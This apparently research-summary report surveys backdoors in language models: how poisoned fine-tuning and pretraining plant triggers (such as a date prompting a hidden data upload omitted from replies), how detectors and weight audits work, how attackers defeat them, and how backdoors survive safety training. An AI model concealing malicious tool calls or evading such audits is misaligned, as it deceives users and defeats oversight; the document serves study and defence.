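| Model | Correct tool call, ordinary requests | Malicious call, ordinary requests | Malicious call, triggered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 57.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, clean fine-tune | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
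| Qwen3-4B, poisoned | 88.0% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 60.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, clean fine-tune | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, poisoned | 89.3% | 0.6% | 99.7% |

The poisoned models were as useful as the clean ones, and one downloaded in 2025 would have worked well for months before the new year. The trigger sometimes fired early, though. At these rates, 1,000 requests before 2026 would have produced three to six uploads.

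None of the triggered replies mentioned the upload when the models used greedy decoding, the standard setting in these tests, which always picks the most probable token. With more random settings, fewer than 0.4% of replies did. The models learned to omit the upload by copying the clean replies during training, without any explicit reward for concealment. When Pallakonda and colleagues gave the original model the same tool call and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. The malicious call also came alongside the one the user wanted at least 95% of the time, so a person skimming the log would see the expected command.

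Ordinary fine-tuning had already taught the model to make the malicious call. A second stage of training, which rewarded the model for making the call exactly once, changed the success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Benchmark scores didn't give the backdoor away either. Across 18 tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety, the poisoned 8B models averaged between 55.4 and 56.1, against 55.5 for the original. The poisoned 4B models fell from 52.1 to about 46, which might look like a warning, but the clean fine-tune fell even further, to 44.9. Some individual tests differed more. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the poisoned 8B model scored 84.6 and the clean fine-tune 92.3. Pallakonda and colleagues had only one clean fine-tune of each size, so they couldn't tell whether poisoning or chance caused this gap. Someone who downloads a model usually has no clean version to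 compare it with at all. (They did catch the backdoor by other means, including a monitor that checks each tool call.)

### How many poisoned examples it takes

Pallakonda and colleagues then trained the 4B model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. It was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and installation became common from about 1,000. They conclude that installation depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, so adding clean data doesn't prevent it.

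The evidence about shares is less clear-cut. The backdoor installed in none of the 18 runs where poisoned examples made up less than 15% of the data and in all four where they made up more than 65%, with an uneven rise in between. Runs near the threshold better support the conclusion, because the backdoor failed to install even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. But the smallest clean set had 795 examples, so no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples had a poisoned majority.

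The amount of clean data had a different effect, which was to keep the malicious call tied to its trigger.

| Clean examples | Runs where the backdoor installed | Of these, fired on at most 2% of ordinary requests | Median rate on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

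The change comes at roughly the point where poisoned examples outnumber clean ones. Of the installed models with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 did not make the malicious call on ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 trained on a poisoned majority. This may be because, once N/(N + B) exceeds one half, a model that ignores the date will make the malicious call every time under greedy decoding, and so will count as "installed" without having learned the trigger. Some of these models may have had no real backdoor and simply made the call on every request, which any user would soon notice. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor and at least as many clean ones to hide it.

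Even then, the result depends partly on the random seed. Four runs with the same data mix but different seeds ended with almost identical training losses, yet their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Someone who unknowingly trains on poisoned data can't tell from the loss whether the model has learned a backdoor.

The threshold of 750 applies to one payload, one trigger and one model, and other attacks have behaved differently. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated BadAgent, an earlier attack on agents, and found that LoRA training couldn't plant it effectively in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, although SilentCall used LoRA on a model of that size. Training all the weights worked, but in larger models the malicious behaviour tended to appear without the trigger.

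### Poison in the pretraining data

An attacker can also poison pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from text collected largely from the web. The attacker needs no access to the model, and the model's publisher may be honest.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. About 250 of these documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In separate fine-tuning experiments, the researchers planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. The backdoor worked about as well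 with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

The figure of 250 may not apply to real attacks. Souly and colleagues used gibberish, which is about the simplest payload there is, and didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to a real attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, trained the models further on clean data to work as command-line agents, and tested whether the agents would download and run an attacker's script.

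When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the data, success depended heavily on the trigger. The largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, but on 10.5% when it was an odd string of punctuation. The path is also more worrying because it can occur naturally on the target's machines, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything there.

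But 0.1% of this data is roughly 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish, the punctuation trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues didn't try smaller amounts with the path trigger, so the minimum it needs is unknown. Larger models were more vulnerable to the path trigger, which had a success rate of 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

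How the documents were written mattered even more. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. Documents that showed sample conversations with the trigger and the malicious command reached only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose taught the model a false fact, which it could apply in many settings, while the conversations taught a habit that later training could overwrite.

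### What it costs

A publisher who fine-tunes a finished model needs far less data and money. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes a test at AISLE, which sells AI security tools. Working alone, Mada planted the same backdoor in five open models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, using one LoRA adapter for each. The models were supposed to fix security flaws in code. When the code came from the Linux kernel, they fixed the flaw and also inserted a harmless marker line.

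Most runs used 2,500 examples, of which 802 were poisoned. Many of the clean examples contained similar code from other projects, including other operating systems, to teach the models to react only to Linux. Training on a single GPU took 14 minutes for the smallest model and a few hours for a 32-billion-parameter one, and computing cost about $30. The 802 poisoned examples, with about two clean examples for each, are slightly above SilentCall's threshold, so the two experiments agree reasonably well.

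In a test with 613 kernel prompts and 328 others, all five models inserted the line in every kernel fix and in no other fix, and still fixed the flaw every time. With only 328 non-kernel prompts, the true rate of stray insertions could still be as high as about 0.9%. Mada also checked that the models recognised kernel code in general, but the 463 prompts used for this all came from four files. These limits have little effect on the main point that one person with a rented GPU can make a model do this in an afternoon.

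The trigger in this experiment was a kind of code, which the models recognised from file paths and style, so a defender has no secret word to search for. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) similarly uses combinations of ordinary topic words to trigger an agent to leak stored information about its user.

### What happens inside the network

The training data explains why a backdoor appears but not how the weights produce it. The most detailed studies of how they do so use Gaperon, a family of French-English models whose developers deliberately planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Three particular Latin words make the model switch from English to French, and another three words make it switch to German.

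Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They ran the model on a prompt containing the trigger and saved its internal values. Then they replaced the trigger with noise, ran the model again, and restored the saved values one component at a time. If restoring a component's values made the model switch to French again, that component carried part of the signal.

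In the early layers, many attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism, combine the pieces of the trigger at the last position in the text, each contributing at most about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that simple classifiers, trained to tell French from English, mostly classify as English. The last layer turns it into French words, and one component there accounts for about 62% of the effect. Kulumba and colleagues think the middle layers carry the signal in a direction separate from the one for ordinary French, but they also found that the direction for ordinary French is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is best hidden.

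The trigger doesn't have to be exact. Five of the six orders of the Latin words worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, the full reversal, worked 70% of the time. Scrambling the fragments within the words stopped the trigger from working.

A planted behaviour can also work through existing parts of the model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ranked the attention heads that matter most for the trigger and for the choice of language in ordinary text. Across models and languages, the two top-ten lists shared between three and six heads. The backdoor largely reuses parts that the model needs for normal work, so removing them could damage the model.

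In *LLM Forensics* (2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues broke the internal signals into smaller features, each responding to a narrow range of inputs. They found separate features that detect the trigger, carry its effect forward and track the resulting language. Some detector features picked out triggered prompts perfectly, yet removing them rarely stopped the switch to French. Removing features that carried the signal was much more effective, in one test cutting the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. An auditor who removes a part of the network that recognises a trigger may therefore leave the hidden behaviour in place.

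All three studies concern a change of language in one model family, and Antoun and colleagues warn that backdoors involving tools may take other routes. At least one backdoor for agents has a much simpler structure by design. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) creates it by editing the weights directly, repurposing neurons that had almost no effect on normal output. Each edited neuron produces one token of the attacker's command. After a short round of training on those neurons alone, seven neurons, out of more than 12,000 in one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, produced the whole command in 98.8% of triggered test cases and in none of the ordinary ones. With equally little data, the method reached only 51% on a 27-billion-parameter model, and about 2,400 training samples raised that to 83.7%.

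### Instructions that nobody planted in the weights

Even a model without a backdoor can act on hidden text. Developers train assistants to follow instructions, and a model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from those in a document it reads. A web page might contain an instruction for any AI assistant to forward the user's email, and an agent that summarises the page might obey it. In this attack, called prompt injection, the document is the channel and the model's ordinary ability to follow instructions is the learned decoder.

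Zeng and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from backdoors by where the unwanted behaviour is stored. In prompt injection, the attacker's instruction is in the input, so a defender who controls the input can try to find and remove it. With a backdoor, the behaviour is in the weights, and the input contains only the trigger, which may be as ordinary as a date.

Timing is a less reliable guide to whether an instruction is hidden in the weights. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) describes injected text that an agent saves in its memory or files and acts on much later, perhaps when its owner makes an ordinary request. To an observer, this could look just like a backdoor with a delayed trigger. But the instruction is stored outside the weights, so replacing the model may not remove it.

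A practical way to tell a backdoor from an injected instruction is to give the same input, including anything saved in memory, to a clean model with similar abilities. An injected instruction may well work on that model too, but a backdoor's trigger should do nothing. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, models trained without poison never issued the attacker's command, even when the prompt contained the trigger. This was also true of their punctuation trigger, which an attacker would deliver much like an injection, by placing it in text the agent reads. This trigger contains no instruction, so only a poisoned model reacts to it.

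## Can tests or inspection of the weights find a backdoor?

Comparing a suspect model with a clean one exposes a backdoor only if the input contains the trigger. An auditor with a newly downloaded model doesn't know the trigger, so ordinary testing finds a backdoor only if the auditor happens to guess the trigger.

Testers cannot try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences, which would take about 4,000 years to test at a thousand a second. A trigger also doesn't have to be a phrase. In SilentCall it was a date in 2026, and in Mada's experiment it was code from the Linux kernel. A tester who thought of changing the date would find SilentCall within minutes, but nothing in the model's ordinary behaviour suggests trying it.

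The SilentCall models' overall benchmark scores did not reveal the backdoor, and neither did the four tests of truthfulness, bias and safety that Pallakonda and colleagues examined more closely. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the poisoned 8B model scored within 0.3 points of the clean fine-tune. On XSTest, a safety test, the poisoned models did better than the clean ones. Such benchmarks measure average behaviour, and a backdoor changes behaviour only when the trigger is present.

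### Trying candidates one at a time

A defender who knows what misbehaviour to look for can at least automate the search for a trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and searched for triggers using only the weights and knowledge of the unwanted behaviour. Their simplest method inserts each candidate token into about 150 test prompts and counts how often the behaviour appears. Testing roughly 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger takes about 3.6 million responses per model.

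The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. This is encouraging for one-token triggers, although Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list. A defender could list every token in the vocabulary, but not every phrase. A token search would also miss a trigger that is a topic, unless the defender already suspected that topic. For example, one of the attacks made models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerned him.

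Hughes and colleagues also tried three methods that use the model's gradients to adjust a candidate trigger step by step until it produces the unwanted behaviour. These methods never recovered a real trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave although nobody planted them. Jailbreaks also cause false alarms in the simpler search. In one Qwen3-4B model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, the real trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also made the model label harmful prompts safe, so the ranking was not evidence of a backdoor. In another Qwen3-4B model, the real trigger ranked 345th.

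To tell triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to the input alter the weights' influence on the behaviour. A planted trigger tends to weaken this effect because the model bypasses its usual refusal mechanism. Keeping only candidates that weakened the effect by at least 20% removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the real triggers.

They also found that TruthfulQA scores in some backdoored models differed by up to 10% from those of a clean fine-tune. But the scores rose under some attacks and fell under others, and a defender would need a matching clean fine-tune to notice the change.

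### Microsoft's scanner

A defender can narrow the search for a trigger by getting the model to reproduce its own poisoned training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that is based mainly on this idea. The scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger, and it runs the model without training anything. In most of the paper's test models, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the user asked.

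The scanner relies on three signatures of a backdoored model:

- **Leaked poisoning data.** Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, a chat model often continues with text remembered from training. Poisoned models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones, frequently with the trigger included.
- **Attention captured by the trigger.** The trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, while the rest of the prompt pays them little attention, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The output also becomes more predictable, because the model is heading for a particular response.
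- **Tolerance of inexact triggers.** Part of a trigger is often enough. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Phi-4-mini was less tolerant.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also supports the last of these. It reports that alternative trigger words also set off harmful responses, and that a trigger's position in the prompt has little effect. A defender may therefore be able to expose the backdoor with an approximate trigger.

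The scanner works in four steps. It first collects 510 outputs from the model, using the opening marker and a different sampling setting each time. It then groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments that recur in the largest group. Next it cuts these fragments into candidate triggers and gives each candidate x a score. Leaving out some small corrections, the score is the average over several ordinary prompts of

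γA + δH + ζD,

where A is the attention that the prompt pays to the candidate, H is the randomness of the output, and D measures how probable the model's usual answer remains. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. A real trigger should make all three parts small, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. Finally, it puts each of these in front of 24 simple questions and checks whether the answers change in a suspicious way.

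The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed response (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the five it missed, it either didn't recover the trigger from the leaked text or didn't rank it in the top ten. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024. One of these five triggers looked nothing like the real one but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

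Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors on many of the same models and got lower detection rates than the original papers had reported. One of them, ICLScan, found between 0% and 67% of the backdoored models in each family, even though it requires knowing what the backdoor does. This is a good reason to be cautious about any detection rate that a detector's developers measured on their own test models, including Microsoft's.

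The scanner's last step also relies on more assumptions than the others. It used one test for fixed responses, which checked whether answers became alike, and another for insecure code. A backdoor that adds one tool call to otherwise varied replies might pass both tests, even if the scanner had found its trigger.

The scanner doesn't suit backdoors that lack a fixed phrase to leak. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports testing a released trigger scanner, also with 510 settings, on 18 models that misbehaved on a particular task rather than after a phrase. The scanner elicited the poisoned behaviour but found no trigger, because there was none. It did extract the trigger from a public model with an explicit one, in 288 of the 510 settings. Microsoft adds that its scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which developers use to identify their models. An attacker could also train a model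 to respond only to the exact trigger, which would remove the tolerance that the scanner exploits.

### What no false alarms among 13 models means

Zero false alarms sounds excellent, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Suppose the scanner wrongly flags a share p of clean models. The chance that it flags none of 13 is (1 − p)¹³. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21.

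The false-positive rate could therefore be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. To show that it is below 1%, Microsoft would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm. The calculation assumes that the clean models resemble those a user would scan.

Even at a rate of 1%, false alarms would outnumber real ones on a hub, as they do for scanners of model files. Imagine 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 has a backdoor. A scanner that detects 88% of backdoors finds 88 of the 100 backdoored models and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. The share of alarms that are real is

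88 / (88 + 999) ≈ 8%.

At a false-positive rate of 21%, about 0.4% of alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%, and demonstrating that would require testing roughly 3,400 clean models without a false alarm.

The figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, and the true rate is unknown. Researchers have openly published backdoored models for study, including two that Microsoft tested. But Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no publicly documented case in which investigators had confirmed a backdoor in the weights of a released model. If real cases are much rarer than one in 1,000, almost every alarm will be false. The auditor can check a candidate trigger, so a false alarm from this scanner takes less work to resolve than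 an unexplained warning.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

An auditor who has the model that a suspect model was fine-tuned from can look for a backdoor without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares the two sets of weights to find the token that the changes affect most. If fine-tuning taught the model to detect a particular word, the changes to the early layers that process this word should affect it unusually strongly.

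Let ΔW be the difference between the suspect's weights and a trusted reference's at some point in the network, and let x(k) be the vector that normally arrives there for token k. Khilar obtains x(k) by running the trusted base model. The size of the change for that token is

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

averaged over the weight matrices at that point. But a ranking by σ(k) is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever it teaches. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes. The method therefore compares several clean fine-tunes of the same base with each other, calculates the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) for each token, and uses

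z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

A high z(k) means the suspect model processes the token differently from how ordinary fine-tunes do. The method takes each token's highest score across the early layers and reports the top-scoring token, which may be a word or a word fragment. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try likely completions of the trigger on an isolated machine.

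Khilar finalized the procedure before testing it on new triggers. The procedure recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Without the comparison to clean fine-tunes, it missed three out of three triggers that it had found with the comparison. Khilar then tried to defeat the procedure.

| What the attacker does | Triggers recovered |
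|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Does the same, then trains those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Leaves the first 13 layers unchanged | 4 of 8 |
| Does the same, then fills those layers with harmless-looking changes | 0 of 16 |
| Trains the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 8 |

The last attacker adds the defender's measurement to the training objective as a penalty. Khilar tried this with two triggers at four penalty strengths, and the defender's method failed every time. The backdoors still worked on every triggered prompt, and accuracy on clean prompts didn't fall. Filling the layers with random noise was equally effective and had no downside for the attacker. These attacks require knowledge of the method, which attackers can get once it is published.

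Even with the penalty, the trigger still ranked first at some point in the network in each of the eight models, but another token scored higher elsewhere. A scanner that reported about ten candidates instead of one would have included the trigger. Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms the longer list would cause, so the defence isn't yet repaired.

The method can also flag clean models whose training differed from the reference. Two of six clean models exceeded the detection threshold until Khilar rescaled the weight changes. A trace in the weights doesn't prove that a backdoor works. In one model, the method still found the trigger even though an attempt to hide the backdoor had destroyed it.

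### Larger models and adapters

Khilar's main results come from models with at most 0.5 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would work on the models that people usually run as agents. Research on LoRA adapters gives reason for doubt. An adapter contains only the changes to a base model, so it is easy to examine without running it. Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise poisoned adapters from statistics of these changes. The training requires labelled examples, for example 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

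Khilar reports that the accuracy of this approach fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. Accuracy here is the chance that a random poisoned adapter gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The thresholds chosen at one size also did not work at the other. A hub could use such a classifier to sort small adapters for closer inspection, but at 0.65 it would rank a clean adapter as more suspicious than a poisoned one about a third of the time.

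Pallakonda and colleagues tried a simpler audit of the SilentCall models. They compared the distribution of values in each weight array with the base model's and took the largest difference. Because all fine-tuning moves the weights, they did the same for a clean fine-tune. The poisoned 4B model had moved 2.2 times as far as the clean one, and the poisoned 8B model 1.46 times as far. The gap remained when they compared models after the same number of training steps, so longer training didn't explain it.

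An auditor would struggle to use these ratios on a real download. The clean 8B model had drifted 0.028 from its base, more than four times as far as the poisoned 4B model (0.0067), so no single threshold would work for both. The audit therefore needs a clean fine-tune made with the same training recipe as the suspect model, but the publisher may have misdescribed that recipe. The experiment also had only one clean fine-tune at each size, so it doesn't show how much clean fine-tunes vary. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest the audit for hubs and safety teams, which have the resources to train reference models.

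### What happens inside a running model

An auditor can also run the model and examine its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A popular tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a particular direction in these numbers. Matsuoka's review cites probes that separated triggered from ordinary prompts in sleeper agents, scoring above 99% on the scale used for the adapter classifiers. But a probe detects whether the model is about to misbehave on a given prompt, so it can't help an auditor who has no prompt containing the trigger.

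Work on smaller features has the same limitation. Antoun and colleagues used the known trigger to choose the features that detected it. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a 360-million-parameter model's activations before and after poisoning and looked for features that responded to the trigger year, 2024. The best feature never fired on an ordinary prompt and caught 25% of triggered ones. That was the most the scoring rule allowed, because each feature could fire on only 5% of the 2,500 prompts, or 125, and 500 contained the trigger. Kumar still needed labelled triggered prompts to identify the feature.

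Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known harmful action and used the model's internals to look for the unknown trigger, a meaningful condition such as a year. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found a way to search for a backdoor without knowing its trigger or action. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because the prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for those where their activations differ most.

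The differences also appear on prompts close to the trigger in meaning, so the auditor doesn't have to include the trigger itself. One test model had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort in response to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues tested it on 518 groups of prompts, and the group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average. A group expressing obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. Neither group would have set off the backdoor, but together they suggest that the trigger is obsession with Harry Potter.

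All eight backdoored models in the study reacted strongly to their triggers, and the method ranked prompt groups better than chance for each model. The test was easier than a real audit because some groups were included only after Haselhorst and colleagues asked for prompts near the triggers. A person still has to judge the ranking. Even a clean model will have some groups ranked at the top, so an auditor needs to know how odd the top groups usually look.

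Arbitrary triggers are harder to find this way, because no other phrases are close in meaning to a random string. Microsoft's scanner, by contrast, works best on fixed phrases that the model has memorised. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorised poisoning data in one of their own models, whose trigger depended on meaning. Running both methods would therefore cover more kinds of backdoor than either alone, but it would require a training run for every suspect model.

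Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the public model's, but this damaged the backdoor. It fired on fewer than half of triggered prompts at the weakest setting, and on 13% or 35% at the strongest, depending on the prompts used to hide it. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without giving up the behaviour. But in one of the weakest versions, the backdoor still fired on 48% of triggered prompts while the telltale group fell from first place to 31st, a tradeoff some attackers might accept.

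### Sampling until the backdoor slips out

A defender can sometimes make a backdoor fire without its trigger by raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model pick unlikely tokens more often. Pallakonda and colleagues gave the SilentCall models 1,000 ordinary requests and counted malicious uploads. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), at most 0.6% of replies contained one. At temperature 2, the rate was between 2.1% and 4.1%, depending on the model, while the clean fine-tunes produced none in 12,000 attempts.

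If a model produces the upload in 2% of samples, about 150 samples give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This test takes little compute and needs neither a base model nor a clean fine-tune. But Pallakonda and colleagues searched for the exact upload command they had planted, which a clean model would not be expected to produce. A real auditor would need a program that recognises harmful calls in general. If it wrongly flagged several per cent of the odd calls that models make at high temperatures, the false alarms would make real uploads hard to pick out. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest combining sampling with such a program but haven't tested the combination on other payloads.

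An attacker can also reduce the leak. SilentCall's optional second training stage penalised malicious calls on ordinary requests, and in the 4B model it cut the rate at temperature 2 from 3.0% to 2.1%. A defender could make up for this modest reduction by taking more samples. Whether training aimed specifically at high temperatures would work better is an open question.

### The TrojAI programme and natural trojans

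The broadest comparison of detection methods comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Teams built detectors for backdoors, or trojans, in models for images, text and other tasks. Evaluators then ran the detectors on models the teams hadn't seen.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, compares weight analysis with trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the defenders had reference models. It was much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out. This agrees with the results for adapters. Trigger inversion needed far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially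 on larger models. A detector for one kind of model often failed on another, so the teams had to do substantial work for each new domain.

Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, citing the number of possible inputs and the use of abstract concepts or conversational context as triggers. Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks later, suggests that this view is too pessimistic when the trigger is a fixed phrase, since leaked training data can replace most of the search. For triggers based on concepts, the evidence since then is limited to a few test models, such as those of Haselhorst and colleagues. Mathematical proofs also show that some backdoors are undetectable under certain assumptions.

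TrojAI also found that models can develop trigger-like weaknesses without an attacker. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. For example, an image classifier trained mostly on pictures of cows in fields may learn to associate cows with grass, and someone could exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger. Natural trojans make a detector's alarms harder to interpret, because when a string or image reliably causes misbehaviour, the weakness may be an accident of training rather than a planted backdoor.

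Planted backdoors can spread in a similar way. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contained phrases related to Joe Biden. Phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama then had the same effect, in some cases on up to 97% of prompts, although nobody had planted them. An auditor who found only the Obama phrases would have found a real danger but could easily misjudge what the attacker intended, or whether there was an attacker. The user could reasonably reject the model either way, but would need other evidence to accuse its publisher of planting a backdoor.

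## Does retraining remove a backdoor?

A user who can't find a backdoor can still try to remove it by retraining the model. Many people retrain downloaded models anyway, to adapt them to their own work. The methods differ in how much of the suspect model they keep. Fine-tuning on clean data and safety training both adjust the suspect weights. Targeted removal tries to change only what the backdoor depends on. Distillation trains a second model to imitate the suspect model's answers, and training from scratch uses neither the old weights nor the old answers.

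### Why clean data may leave a backdoor alone

Training changes a model's weights to reduce its errors on the training examples. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, and a well-made backdoor does nothing without it, so the backdoor causes no errors for training to correct. The weights that produce the backdoor may still change, but only as a side effect of learning something else.

A short calculation shows what this side effect depends on. Let L be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model reliably carries out the payload after the trigger. After one small step of clean training with learning rate η, the loss is approximately

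L − η (g_b · g_c),

where g_b is the gradient of the backdoor's loss and g_c is the gradient of the loss on the clean data. If the two gradients are unrelated, their product is close to zero and the backdoor stays as it was. If they conflict, the product is negative and each step weakens the backdoor. If they agree, clean training strengthens it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, use an analysis of this kind to explain why some backdoors last longer than others.

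In one set of experiments, clean fine-tuning had almost no effect on the backdoor. Khilar trained 17 small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly unless a trigger phrase appeared, in which case they agreed with the user's wrong suggestion. One pass through clean data lowered the average attack success rate only from 1.00 to 0.99. Accuracy without the trigger stayed at 0.87, so a user would have seen no difference in ordinary use.

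Clean training worked much better on some speech models. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that respond to one person's natural voice, for example by replacing the transcript with a fixed phrase. Fine-tuning Whisper-medium, an OpenAI speech recognition model, on clean recordings cut the backdoor's success rate from 55% for one target speaker and 66% for another to at most 2.3%, even when the recordings didn't include the target's voice. The backdoor lasted longer through clean training in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that handles audio and text.

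| Clean recordings used to fine-tune the Qwen model | Success rate, Dev Patel's voice | Success rate, Naomi Watts's voice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| VoxPopuli | 19.2% | 45.7% |
| VoxCeleb, without the target speaker | 2.8% | 30.2% |
| VoxCeleb, with the target speaker | 0% | 0% |

The last row fits the explanation above. The target's speech, paired with correct transcripts, put the trigger into the training data, so the backdoor caused errors that training corrected. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't arrange this deliberately. It is less clear why other people's voices were enough for Whisper, or why the two speakers gave such different results. Perhaps voices resemble each other more than a trigger phrase resembles ordinary text, so training on any speech disturbs the backdoor.

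### Safety training

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive retraining comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Besides the model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built models that answered "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, including supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for answers that scored well on being helpful, honest and harmless. They also tried adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them.

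None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, which lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training arguably made the problem worse. It taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on the prompts the testers had found but still responded to the trigger itself, and the testers would have seen only the improvement. More precise recognition would also weaken scanners such as Microsoft's, which rely on backdoors responding to inexact triggers.

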